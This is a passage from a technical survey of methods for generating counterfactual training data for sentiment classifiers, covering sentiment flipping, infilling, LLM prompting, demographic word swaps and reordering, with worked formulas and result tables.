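The rewritten reviews contain eight common kinds of edit: replacing modifiers, inserting modifiers, inserting phrases, weakening a claim with a qualifier, taking a different perspective on the same fact, recasting a fact as a hope, suggesting sarcasm, and changing a rating. For example, a world that "is fantastic" becomes one that is "supposed to be fantastic", and a score of 3 out of 10 becomes 8 out of 10. An antonym program can replace modifiers, but it can't do most of the others. For instance, it couldn't produce "supposed to be fantastic", because it would replace "fantastic" to make the review negative.

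Two editors of the same review mostly changed different parts of it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton recorded the positions where each editor replaced or inserted words, then divided the number of positions both editors changed by the number that at least one changed. The overlap was 25.5% overall, about what you'd get if each editor changed ten places and they had four in common. It fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for reviews of more than 300.

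An editor can usually reverse a review's sentiment in more than one way, especially if the review is long. Each revision probably leaves in some opinions that another editor would have reversed, which causes the myopia that Fan and colleagues describe. To see what the edits had missed, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton cut the edited words out of the training reviews and trained models on what remained. Three simpler models then labeled 58% to 60% of intact reviews correctly, while BERT did slightly worse than chance. The remaining words therefore contain a little information about the label, but this test can't show whether it comes from missed opinions or from shortcuts.

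Training on both revisions would cover more of each review, but it would upset the balance between the labels. In the invented example, two flipped copies of all 100 reviews would leave "free" in 120 negative and 180 positive reviews, so the word would become evidence of a positive review. Giving each copy half the weight of an original fixes this. The same correction applies to any program that makes several copies per review.

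### Blanking words and filling them in

Text infilling automates the search for new wording. A program blanks out part of a text, and a language model fills the blanks to suit the opposite label. Yang and colleagues' replacement step is a simple version, limited to one word at a time and to words in a lexicon. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) drops the lexicon and lets the model's output determine how many words go in a blank.

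AutoCAD uses a RoBERTa classifier trained on the originals to choose which words to blank. It measures how much a tiny change in each word's numerical representation affects the classifier's score for the correct label, and blanks the words with the largest effect. It skips texts that the classifier mislabels, on the assumption that the classifier is more likely to be using the right words when its label is correct. This is a weak safeguard, because a classifier that treats "horror" as a sign of a negative review will still label most negative horror reviews correctly.

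The blanks are filled by T5, a language model that learned to fill blanks during pretraining. Wen and colleagues fine-tune it on the original texts, so they don't need hand-made pairs. T5 receives the blanked text with its correct label and learns to restore the missing words. But the surrounding text often gives those words away, so T5 could learn to ignore the label. The training loss therefore has a second term:

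$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log P(z_t\mid c_t,y)\;-\;\alpha\sum_t\log\bigl(1-P(z_t\mid c_t,\hat{y})\bigr).$$

Here $z_t$ is a missing token, $c_t$ is the blanked text plus the tokens already restored, $y$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}$ is the opposite one. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$ (0.3 for sentiment), penalizes T5 for restoring "boring" when the label is "positive". Wen and colleagues measured the term's effect on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It raised the share of copies with a changed label there from 42% to 69%.

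To make a copy, the program gives T5 the blanked text with the opposite label. The RoBERTa classifier then labels the copy, and the program discards it if the two labels differ. Like Yang and colleagues' extra step, this filter removes useful copies that the classifier mislabels because of a shortcut.

Wen and colleagues tested the copies by training four BERT-style models on about 8,500 examples from SST-2, with and without one copy of each. The copies raised average accuracy on IMDb, Yelp and two sets of hand-edited film reviews by 2.7 to 4.6 points. AutoCAD beat Yang and colleagues' method for three of the four models. However, replacing random words with synonyms, which should not change the sentiment, also raised the average for all four models, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. Some of AutoCAD's gain therefore probably comes from more varied text rather than flipped labels.

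For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on several datasets of paired sentences. The user can mark where the blanks go and choose a kind of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight kinds, including negation, insertion, deletion and moving key phrases.

These options control the type of change but not the resulting sentiment, so people still have to label the copies, as Wen and colleagues point out. Wu and colleagues estimate that labeling them takes around 70% less annotation effort than writing copies by hand. The output also needs some cleaning. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), the researchers had to delete placeholder words that Polyjuice had left in some sentences.

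Polyjuice does have one advantage over AutoCAD. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that Polyjuice generates its edits independently of the classifier. This is useful for training data because the classifier's shortcuts can't influence what gets edited, but it is a weakness if the aim is to explain the classifier's decisions.

### Minimal edits and freer rewriting

Most of these methods try to change as little of the original wording as possible. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits often produce unnatural sentences or fail to reverse the sentiment. For example, Yang and colleagues' program deletes "worst" from "The motorcycle is the worst part in the game", and Wang and Culotta's replaces it with "good". One version of Howard and colleagues' program rewrites the sentence as "The best part of the game is the motorcycle chase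 sequence."

Their program builds a new sentence around the topic words of the old one. It finds these words by linking the text to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, which mostly picks out nouns and noun phrases such as "movie" and "plot devices". Then a GPT-2 model writes the copy. There are two of these models, one fine-tuned only on positive sentences and the other only on negative ones, and the choice between them sets the label. The program searches for the text $y$ with the highest value of

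$$p(y\mid x)-\lambda\sum_j(1-C_j),$$

where $x$ is the opening of the original sentence, $C_j$ is 1 if the copy contains topic word $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is a large penalty. The looser version keeps only the first word of the original as the opening. The closer version keeps the longest opening that an existing sentiment classifier considers neutral.

Howard and colleagues compared sources of copies by training RoBERTa-base on 8,173 sentences from IMDb reviews plus 2,203 copies from each source. In the table below, edit distance measures how much a copy differs from the original, and perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text (lower usually means more fluent).

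| Source of copies | Edit distance | Perplexity | Successful reversals, checked by hand | Accuracy on revised test set | Accuracy on Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No copies | – | – | – | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 29.1 | 24% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Wang and Culotta | 13 | 65.6 | 28% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Howard and colleagues, closer | 48 | 12.7 | 46% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
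| Howard and colleagues, looser | 89 | 14.1 | 40% | 93.4% | 91.8% |
| Crowd workers | 20 | 19.3 | – | 96.1% | 91.9% |

The hand-check column has the most worrying results. Howard and colleagues read each program's copies of 50 sentences without knowing which program had made them, and even the best program's copies failed more than half the time. They counted ungrammatical sentences as failures, but these probably do less harm in training than fluent sentences with the wrong label. This may be why the copies helped anyway.

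Part of the gain may also come from extra data. The two GPT-2 models learned to write positive and negative sentences from SST-2, so their copies contain information from labeled sentences that the rival programs didn't have. (They trained on the SST-2 test sentences too, so I'd put little weight on improvements on that test.)

In Howard and colleagues' other tests, examples that stayed fairly close to the original generally worked better. When they had several candidates per sentence, training on the most similar ones rather than the least similar raised accuracy by 0.5 points on Amazon and 0.8 on Twitter, but made almost no difference on Yelp. Dropping the topic words, so that GPT-2 wrote a new sentence with the opposite sentiment, lowered accuracy on every test except the ordinary IMDb one.

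The counting argument predicts this, since a freer rewrite keeps a topic word such as "horror" but may drop "free", "her" or "will". Freer rewriting is therefore a reasonable choice when the suspected shortcuts are nouns. A minimal edit keeps the other words too, provided it does reverse the sentiment.

Freer rewriting isn't necessarily more varied. Distinct word pairs made up 45% of the closer version's text, compared with 56% of Yang and colleagues' copies. Freer rewriting was also slow with the tools of 2022. Single sentences took 75 minutes on 32 GPUs, and whole reviews took too long to be practical.

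### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can reverse the sentiment of a whole review by following a written instruction, without training on edited pairs. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the researchers gave GPT-4o a text and its true label and asked for the smallest change that would flip the sentiment. Their prompt included one example, in which "I love this movie" becomes "I dislike this movie".

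*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) prompts a language model for an edit that would make a classifier change its prediction. This suits a study of how a classifier decides. For training data, a prompt for a change in the true sentiment is better, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can change its prediction even when the sentiment stays the same.

The example in that study shows the strength of prompting and a common problem with it. The model rewrote "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." It removed all three complaints, so the copy wouldn't cause myopia. But it also dropped "the audience", although the prompt asked for minimal changes. If "audience" were a shortcut, this copy wouldn't help to balance it.

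More detailed prompts can direct the model to particular words. The prompt in *SALAD* (2025) includes information about words from the parts of speech that most affect a classifier's accuracy. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, have the model identify the important words, find replacements, and substitute them. They tested this on topic classification and sentence pairs in six languages, not on reviews. They found four recurring errors, the most prominent of which they call "copy-paste", and found that flaws in the rewritten examples limited the gains from training on them.

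### Trying again when the label doesn't flip

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, give the language model more than one attempt. Their program, iFlip, works as follows:

1. The language model rewrites the review with minimal changes.
2. A BERT classifier labels the copy. If it has the requested label, the program stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and revises the copy, up to five times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced it, or a critique that the language model writes itself.

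The table gives the share of IMDb reviews whose predicted label flipped, for one-step prompting and for iFlip with written critiques. iFlip uses the BERT classifier to determine when to stop. RoBERTa was not used to make these copies.

| Language model | One-step, judged by BERT | iFlip, judged by BERT | One-step, judged by RoBERTa | iFlip, judged by RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-7B | 58.5% | 98.4% | 58.5% | 93.1% |
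| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% | 98.0% | 68.6% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 94.2% |

When BERT classifies the rewritten reviews, iFlip scores much better than one-step prompting for the two smaller models and somewhat better for the largest. But this test favors iFlip, which keeps revising a review until BERT changes its prediction. When RoBERTa classifies the reviews instead, iFlip loses its advantage for Llama, the strongest of the three models. Current language models are much stronger than any of these, so repeated attempts may now add little on film reviews.

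Even for the smaller models, the repeated attempts explain only part of the difference. iFlip averaged 0.13 revisions per IMDb review with OLMo and 0.01 with Llama, so most copies flipped on the first attempt. The first prompt must account for much of the gap with OLMo. Feedback also added little, since iFlip still flipped 96.4% of the reviews with OLMo without it.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus measured how much the text changed by comparing numerical summaries of the meaning of the original and rewritten texts, where a score of 1 means identical. With written critiques, iFlip scored 0.82 for OLMo, 0.88 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama, while one-step prompting scored 0.58, 0.90 and 0.87. So the extra flips generally didn't require much more rewriting. On IMDb with OLMo, iFlip took 4.6 hours on one older GPU with written critiques, and 3.2 to 3.8 hours with the other kinds of feedback.

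All these flip rates come from classifiers. The user study had three participants and covered ten news articles, so it gives no direct evidence of how many film reviews actually changed sentiment.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the copies:

| Training data | IMDb | Human-edited reviews | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 77.9% | 50.1% | 75.0% |
| Originals and human edits | 92.7% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
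| Originals and iFlip copies, OLMo | 90.7% | 72.0% | 88.3% |
| Originals and iFlip copies, Llama | 91.7% | 90.9% | 88.7% |

The first row makes the copies look more useful than they probably are, because that classifier had half as much training data as the others and did no better than guessing on human-edited reviews. For comparison, the BERT model that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained on 1,707 original reviews reached 82.2% accuracy on their revised test set.

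The comparison between human edits and Llama's copies is fairer because both use the same amount of data. Llama's copies scored within about a point of the human edits on all three tests, a good result for a method that needs no human editors.

OLMo's copies did much worse on the human-edited reviews, even though 98.4% of the copies had flipped BERT's prediction. When the feedback was a list of influential words instead of a critique, OLMo's copies flipped the prediction slightly less often but gave 90% to 91% accuracy. A high flip rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful the copies will be.

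*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares copies made by prompting a language model with copies made from a word list. It does so on a related task, labeling the opinion about one aspect of a product or service. The classifier scored 62.8% for robustness on edited texts when trained without copies, 64.1% with copies from a word list, 68.7% with copies from prompting alone, and 74.6% with the paper's own method, which validates the copies before training. Validation may matter as much as the switch from word lists to prompting, although the methods also differ in how they generate the copies.

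### Choosing a method

The reliability figures below come from different tests and different judges, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Cost | Variety | Reliability of the new label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $0.65 and five minutes per review | High, including sarcasm and changes of perspective | About 98% passed inspection |
| Word replacement | Seconds of computing per review | Low, mostly antonyms and deletions | 24% to 28% succeeded in a hand check of sentences |
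| Infilling | Training a model to fill the blanks, plus labeling for Polyjuice | Medium, limited by the choice of blanks or edit type | Depends on a classifier or on human labels |
| Prompting | Computing time or fees for a large model | High in principle, but the model may change too much | 92% to 96% with Llama in one step, according to classifiers |

For most new training sets, prompting a strong language model is the best choice. The prompt should state the true label, ask the model to reverse every opinion in the review, and list any suspected shortcuts the model must leave unchanged. Word replacement still makes sense for very large collections of short texts, or when a researcher needs to know exactly which words changed. Infilling is harder to recommend now because it takes more setup than prompting, and a classifier or a person still has to confirm the label.

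A budget for human work covers more copies if people check them than if they write them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid $0.15 for each check in the sentence-pair part of their study. At that rate, checking 1,707 copies once would cost about $256, compared with $1,110 for writing them, though a film review takes longer to read than a pair of sentences. For the test set, people should still write the edits or at least check every one, because mislabeled copies there make every accuracy figure less trustworthy, while a few among thousands of training examples may do little damage.

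## Swapping words that identify a group

A group-word swap changes who a review is about but keeps its label. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) give the example "Sue's restaurant was to die for" in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. Replacing "Sue" with "Yitong" leaves the review just as positive, because neither name expresses an opinion.

Swapping words that identify a group is easier than flipping the sentiment, but the program still has to find all the words that identify the person's group, replace them consistently, and repair the grammar. For example, "The actress gives her best performance in years" becomes "The actor gives his best performance in years", and both versions keep the label "positive".

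### Which groups to swap

Most research on swaps is about gender, race and age. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, counted roughly 42 papers on gender, 35 on race and 33 on age, but only five on disability and three on religion. Lohia's own word list covers these five attributes and nationality.

After choosing an attribute, researchers have to divide it into groups. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) uses two groups for gender, three for age and five for religion. Qian and colleagues include non-binary people and take their racial groups from the US census, though they criticize the census for counting people of Arab descent as white.

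With two groups, every word has one partner. With five religions, a review that mentions a Hindu character needs four copies, one for each other religion. It's tempting to make only one, for a religion chosen at random, but this doesn't fully balance the data. Suppose $k$ groups have equal numbers of reviews, and each review gets one copy about a randomly chosen other group. On average, the gap in the share of positive reviews between any two groups then shrinks to

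$$\frac{k-2}{2(k-1)}$$

of its original size. This is zero for two groups, a quarter for three and three eighths for five, so a gap of 20 points between two religions would still be 7.5 points. Making all $k-1$ copies closes the gap. So does giving the single random copy $k-1$ times the weight of an original, at least on average.

A review often contains several words for the same group, and changing only one of them can produce nonsense. Lohia's example is "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church", where a one-word swap puts a statue of Vishnu in a church. Lohia therefore swaps words together as well as one by one. This produces three copies of "She is going to church", one with "he", one with "temple", and one with both. The number of copies grows quickly, because $m$ words with one replacement each allow $2^m-1$ combinations. Lohia uses a grammar checker and language models to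 remove unrealistic copies.

It might make sense to test a classifier on many combinations of swaps. For training, one consistently swapped copy per target group is probably better, because otherwise a review with six group words would add many more copies than a review with one and count far more.

### What belongs on the word list

The best-known list, from Lu and colleagues, has 124 pairs of gendered words. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, show two ways that swapping words from such a list can go wrong. In one biography, Laura has a passion for programming "after teaching herself some Python". The program changes "Laura" to "Anthony" and "her" to "his" but leaves "herself", which isn't on the list. In another, a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" becomes a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

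Some lists also contain words that don't belong there. Görge and colleagues found that published lists included "nurse" as a word for women, and also the pair "cow" and "bull". A list should include only words that state the group, not words that are merely associated with it. Qian and colleagues change "he is Henry's favorite doctor" to "she is Henry's favorite doctor", but deliberately don't change "doctor" to "nurse". The copy is added so that "doctor" appears with both pronouns, and changing the profession too would defeat that purpose.

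Words for race cause the most trouble, because "black" and "white" usually describe colors. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) presents a rule-based swap that leaves certain fixed phrases alone, such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine". It also skips quotations, computer code and web addresses.

Film reviews would need a longer list of exceptions. "Black comedy" and "black-and-white photography" don't refer to race, and a gender swap would turn the title *Pretty Woman* into *Pretty Man*. Skipping quotations protects titles in quotation marks, but many reviewers write titles without quotation marks.

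### Names

Names usually indicate gender too, so a program that changes only the other gendered words can produce "Elizabeth ... he ... king". Lu and colleagues avoided this by leaving a gendered word unchanged if it refers to someone the text names. *It's All in the Name* gives the example "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive" to show the problem with this rule. Because "he" refers to Tom, the copy is identical to the original, and the training data then link "he" with "executive" twice.

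The paper warns that this could strengthen the bias. For a sentiment classifier the effect is probably milder, because an identical copy doesn't change the share of reviews that are positive. But if a fraction $v$ of the reviews about each group name the person, and so get identical copies, the gap between the groups shrinks only to $v$ times its original size. In the earlier example, 30% of reviews with "actress" were positive and 60% of those with "actor". With $v=0.4$, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 12 instead of closing.

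The solution in *It's All in the Name* is to swap first names too. The researchers took names from US Social Security records, which give the number of boys and girls with each name. They wanted partners to be similar in two ways:

- **How common the names are.** If "James" became "Sybil", a rare name, then "Sybil" would appear mostly in texts that were originally about James. It would become a new sign of a text about a man.
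- **How strongly they indicate gender.** "Taylor" is common for both sexes. If "John" were its partner, a text about a male Taylor would still be about a man after the swap.

Each name is a point on a chart of these counts, and a standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, pairs the names so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. This gives 2,500 pairs. Name-recognition software then classifies words such as "Rose", "Amber" and "Mark" as either a person's name or an ordinary word.

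Swapping names in fixed pairs can still make a text inconsistent. One biography spells a woman's name "Christina" in one sentence and "Kristina" in the next, so the swap renamed her Joe and then Gilbert. In film reviews, the swap will also produce actors and directors who don't exist. This shouldn't affect the sentiment label, although a classifier pretrained on text containing a famous name will treat its replacement differently.

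### Repairing the grammar

The English pronoun "her" has two masculine counterparts. It should become "his" in "her teacher was proud" but "him" in "proud of her". Lu and colleagues used software that labels each word's part of speech to tell the two uses apart.

Demir and colleagues use the neighboring words instead. Their program changes "her" to "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and to "his" otherwise. In "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it", the first "her" correctly becomes "him" and the second "his". The rules also work in reverse, so a second swap restores the original text.

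Reviews contain harder cases. In "the script gave her character some depth", "her" should become "his", but a rule based only on "gave" would choose "him". "Her" should become "him" in "I loved her in this film" but "his" in "I loved her performance", so here the program has to look at the word after "her".

Spanish and Hebrew need much more repair, because other words in the sentence have to agree with the noun. In Spanish, "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) becomes "la ingeniera experta" for a woman, and all three words change. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, do this in four steps:

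1. Software analyzes the sentence and records each word's dictionary form, its gender and number, and the word it depends on.
2. The program changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. A statistical model works out which other words must change gender.
4. Another model produces the new form of each word, such as "experta" from "experto".

In step 3, the model looks for the most probable set of grammatical tags (gender and number for each word), where

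$$P(\text{tags})\propto\prod_{w} k(t_w)\,a(t_w,t_h).$$

$t_w$ is the tag of word $w$, and $t_h$ is the tag of the word it depends on. The factor $a$ is high when the two words agree in the way the language requires for their parts of speech and the type of link between them, as an adjective and its noun do in Spanish. The factor $k$ is larger than 1 if the word keeps its old tag and 1 otherwise, which discourages unnecessary changes.

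Zmigrod and colleagues compared their program's output with 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had rewritten. The program produced the right form for about 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun that it changed first. But the precision and recall they report imply that only about a fifth of the words needed a new gender, so a program that changed only the noun would have got about 80% of the tags right. Their simpler model found 74% of the words that needed a change in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, well above the 51% and 40% that hand-written agreement rules found.

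Nouns joined by "and" caused many of the errors. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), the program may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine. Such nouns don't usually have to share a gender, and the model cannot detect that both describe the same man.

### Swapping every review or only some

The usual method adds a swapped copy of every text. *It's All in the Name* instead proposes swapping each document with probability one half and training on the result, without adding copies. The researchers avoid copies because duplicated text has odd statistics. Almost every word occurs an even number of times, and the vocabulary is small for the amount of text. They assume this could harm the word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) they were training, but they don't test the assumption separately. For a BERT-style classifier, the main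 benefit is probably that the training set doesn't grow.

Swapping half the reviews closes the gap only on average. With 100 reviews for "actress" and 100 for "actor", as in the earlier example, chance would typically leave a difference of about 7 points in either direction. With 20,000 reviews, the difference would be under one point. In a small dataset, swapping exactly half of the reviews in each combination of word and label avoids this problem. For example, 15 of the 30 positive "actress" reviews and 35 of the 70 negative ones would be swapped. Each word then has 45 positive and 55 negative reviews.

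Qian and colleagues also replace the texts, but their program always chooses a different group from the original. If every text mentions one man or one woman, this reverses the gap instead of closing it, because all the texts about women started out as texts about men. In practice the reversal will be partial, because the program leaves some texts unchanged and alters only one person in the others. Keeping the original group with probability $1/k$ would fix the problem.

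Lohia adds copies only for texts where some swap changes the classifier's prediction. This concentrates on the classifier's mistakes and saves training time, but it no longer guarantees balance, because it leaves out copies that the classifier already labels correctly but that would still help even out the counts.

### Swaps that make a review false or change its tone

A swap often makes a true sentence false. Qian and colleagues' examples include a King Victor in place of Queen Victoria, and African American pikemen fighting for Scotland at the Battle of Bannockburn in 1314. Four experts checked 300 of the human-written examples and estimated that 5.7% contained a factual change that might offend people. For sentiment classification, a false sentence is mostly harmless, because a reviewer's opinion of a book is just as clear whether the book is about King Victor or Queen Victoria.

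A change of tone is more serious because it can affect the label. "Bachelor" and "spinster" both mean an unmarried adult, but "spinster" is unflattering. The meaning of some reviews also depends on the group they mention. An invented example is the complaint "Once again, the only woman in the film is there to be rescued." If "man" replaces "woman", the sentence describes something unusual, and a reader might even take it as praise.

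Demir and colleagues measured how often this kind of dependence occurs in requests to language models. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. A language model judged that in 379 of them (15%), the difference changed what a correct answer should contain. The share is probably lower for reviews, where the label depends only on the reviewer's opinion, but it's high enough that someone should read a sample of the swapped reviews.

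Lohia's program also replaces words that influence the classifier with their antonyms, to find more texts where the prediction changes, but this addition is unsuitable for sentiment. For example, "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman", and the copy keeps the original label. This closes the gap between the group words, but it also teaches the classifier to ignore the difference between "polite" and "rude", which it should use.

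### Word lists, trained rewriters and language models

Researchers have also trained models to rewrite the text, so that they don't have to write more rules. Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowd workers to create PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 text snippets, each with a rewritten version. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, and the rest are split almost evenly between race and age. They then used the dataset to fine-tune BART, a language model with 406 million parameters. The model takes a text, a word in it that refers to a person, and a target group, and it rewrites every reference to that person to match the group.

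The rewriter's advantage over rules is clearest when a sentence mentions two people. In one example, a woman bends over to kiss "her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". The rewriter changes the first "her" to "his" and correctly leaves the second, which refers to the friend. AugLy, a rule-based program, produces "him friends cheek", and TextFlint, also rule-based, changes nothing. On the test set, the rewriter's output differed from the human version by 5.2 words on average, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint.

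The rewriter makes mistakes of its own. Asked to turn the "idealistic kid" in one PANDA film review into a senior, it produced "idealistic old man", which adds a gender that "kid" doesn't specify. It also changes only one attribute of one person at a time, so a review about several women needs several passes.

Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, train a similar rewriter without human examples. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he", and the program does the rest:

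1. It collects BERT's representations of the two words in many sentences and trains a classifier to separate them. Words that the classifier places clearly on one side go on the list.
2. A second model rearranges each word's representation so that the gender information is in a few of its numbers. Replacing these with the average for the other gender gives the representation of the partner word.
3. The program swaps the words in a large collection of text, adding the name pairs from *It's All in the Name*. A language model then marks words that look out of place, and BART fills in better ones.
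4. BART trains on the originals and the corrected copies, and learns to do the whole rewrite in one step.

The table compares this method with a plain swap using a hand-made list and name pairs. Lower perplexity is better. A BERT model estimated how often the gender had changed.

| Text | Perplexity, biographies | Perplexity, online comments | Gender changed, biographies | Gender changed, online comments |
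| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 41.0 | 69.7 | 0% | 16% |
| Plain swap | 43.5 | 76.4 | 99% | 79% |
| FairFlow with a hand-made list | 42.8 | 65.8 | 99% | 78% |
| FairFlow with its own list | 39.9 | 64.0 | 99% | 71% |

The online comments are closer to reviews, and the fully automatic version made the fewest successful swaps on them. The judge is unreliable on comments. It gave the unchanged originals a score of 16%, so even a perfect swap might score only about 84%, and the plain swap does well by that standard. FairFlow's output has a lower perplexity than the originals, which suggests that it also tidies up spelling and slang. This makes the copies easier to read but changes words that should have stayed the same.

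FairFlow's automatic list is a particular problem for sentiment because it pairs "beautiful" with "handsome" and "human" with "female". Swapping these words directly would turn "a beautiful, deeply human film" into "a handsome, deeply female film". The correction step may catch some of these errors, but a person can read the list and delete such pairs in a few minutes.

Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT also produced good swaps without extra training. Their main objections were that it was expensive and skipped some names, especially those of public figures. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was less reliable and changed the beauty contest "Miss Earth" to "Mister Hero". Prices have since fallen a lot and models have improved, so cost is now a much weaker objection for a few thousand reviews.

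A language model can help with the swap without rewriting the whole review. Görge and colleagues use one only for narrow subtasks, such as drawing up word lists, and guide it with rules and checks. They offer a basic swap and a version that takes grammar and context into account. For reviews, it is sensible to take possible replacements from the word list and use the language model to choose among them. The model can then choose between "him" and "his", or recognize that "black" describes a comedy, without changing the rest of the review.

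Rules alone are still worth using when speed matters. Demir and colleagues chose them because their program has to swap words in every response a language model produces during training, and because they worried that a second language model might introduce changes of its own. They note that their program doesn't change names or indirect clues to a person's group. It also swaps every word on the list, including words for people other than the one in question, and its pronoun rules fail on some rare constructions.

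For reviews, the first limit matters more than the second, since the aim is usually to swap everyone. A review that still says "Nancy" next to "he" is odd, and the name still indicates the original gender. Combining their rules with the name pairs would cover most English reviews, and a language model could handle the remaining sentences.

### Swapping the group and flipping the sentiment in one copy

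Making both kinds of edit at once turns a negative review of an actress into a positive review of an actor, which does nothing to close the gap between "actress" and "actor".

Suppose equal numbers of reviews contain word A and word B, and shares $p$ and $q$ of them are positive. Each review gets one copy with both edits. The copies that contain A come from reviews with B, and their labels are reversed, so a share $1-q$ of them are positive. Likewise, a share $1-p$ of the copies that contain B are positive. Together with the originals, the shares are

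$$\text{A: }\frac{p+1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{B: }\frac{q+1-p}{2}.$$

The difference between them is still $p-q$. Either edit alone would reverse the gap in the copies, which would then cancel the gap in the originals. Making both edits reverses it twice, so the copies have the same gap as the originals.

More generally, suppose each review gets on average $s$ copies with only a swap, $f$ with only a flip and $b$ with both. The gap is then multiplied by

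$$\frac{1+b-s-f}{1+b+s+f}.$$

For "actress" at 30% and "actor" at 60%, this gives the following results:

| Copies added to the originals | "Actress", share positive | "Actor", share positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 60% |
| A swapped copy of each review | 45% | 45% |
| A flipped copy of each review | 50% | 50% |
| One copy of each review with both edits | 35% | 65% |
| A swapped copy and a flipped copy of each review | 53% | 43% |
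| A swapped copy of half the reviews and a flipped copy of the other half | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| A swapped copy, a flipped copy and a copy with both edits | 50% | 50% |

The fifth row shows the problem with making the two kinds of copy separately and adding them all. Each kind closes the gap by itself, so together they overcorrect, and "actress" becomes the more positive word. Halving the weight of each copy fixes this, as it does with two flipped copies per review.

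CoBA, which uses votes from several classifiers to choose which words to change, appears to combine gender swaps with other edits. According to Jin and colleagues, a language model first changes the parts of a text that determine its label. The program then replaces gendered words with words for the other gender, and the language model writes a new text from the result.

Their examples are less consistent. In one copy, from a dataset of sentence pairs, a woman on the phone becomes a man and the label changes too. In a copy of a film review, the verdict changes from negative to positive, but "his characters" and "the evil brother" stay the same. In their experiment on gender bias, they also count gendered words among the shortcuts that the language model is supposed to preserve. If a share $c$ of the copies change both the group word and the label, and the rest change only the label, the gap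 shrinks to $c$ times its original size. So the effect on group words could range from a complete correction to none.

Copies with both edits don't balance the words that the program swaps, but they balance other shortcuts, such as "horror", just as well as an ordinary flip would.

The safest approach is to make the flipped copies first, with the group words unchanged, and then run the swap on both the originals and the flipped copies. Every text then has a partner with the same label and the other group word, so the gap closes exactly, even if the program flipped only some of the reviews. The swap takes much less work than the flip, so making the extra copies adds little work.

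## Changing the order of sentence parts

Reordering the parts of a sentence keeps the same words, unlike flipping the sentiment or swapping group words. On its own, it doesn't create a counterfactual about sentiment, because the label normally stays the same. Since the word counts also stay the same, adding reordered copies leaves a shortcut such as "free" as unbalanced across the labels as before.

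Reordering still makes a flipped copy less repetitive, and it can stop a classifier from relying on where a phrase appears. If most reviewers put their verdict last, a classifier may learn to rely on the last sentence and do badly on reviews that open with the verdict. A flipped copy in the original order doesn't correct this. Position also matters because classifiers often process only the start of a long text. Jin and colleagues limited some of theirs to 300 tokens, so the input might leave out a verdict at the end of a long review.

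### Swapping words at random

The simplest method is *EDA* ("easy data augmentation"; Wei and Zou, 2019), which randomly replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms, deletes words, and swaps pairs of words. The number of swaps depends on the sentence's length, so a setting of 10% means two swaps in a 20-word sentence. In the paper's example, "on the back roads of life" becomes "on roads back the of life". The swap breaks the grammar, but the sentence still contains the description of the film as a "superior human comedy", so its label still fits.

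In other sentences, swapping two words can reverse the sentiment. The invented sentence "It is not boring but very funny" has seven words, so 21 swaps are possible. Swapping "boring" with "funny" gives "It is not funny but very boring", and swapping "not" with "very" gives "It is very boring but not funny". Both copies are grammatical and negative, but EDA would label them positive.

Wei and Zou checked whether their edits preserve labels by training a network on unedited product reviews and plotting its internal outputs for originals and edited copies. The outputs for the copies were close to those for their originals. This is weak evidence that word swaps preserve labels, because a network that mostly ignores word order would produce similar outputs even if a swap had changed the meaning.

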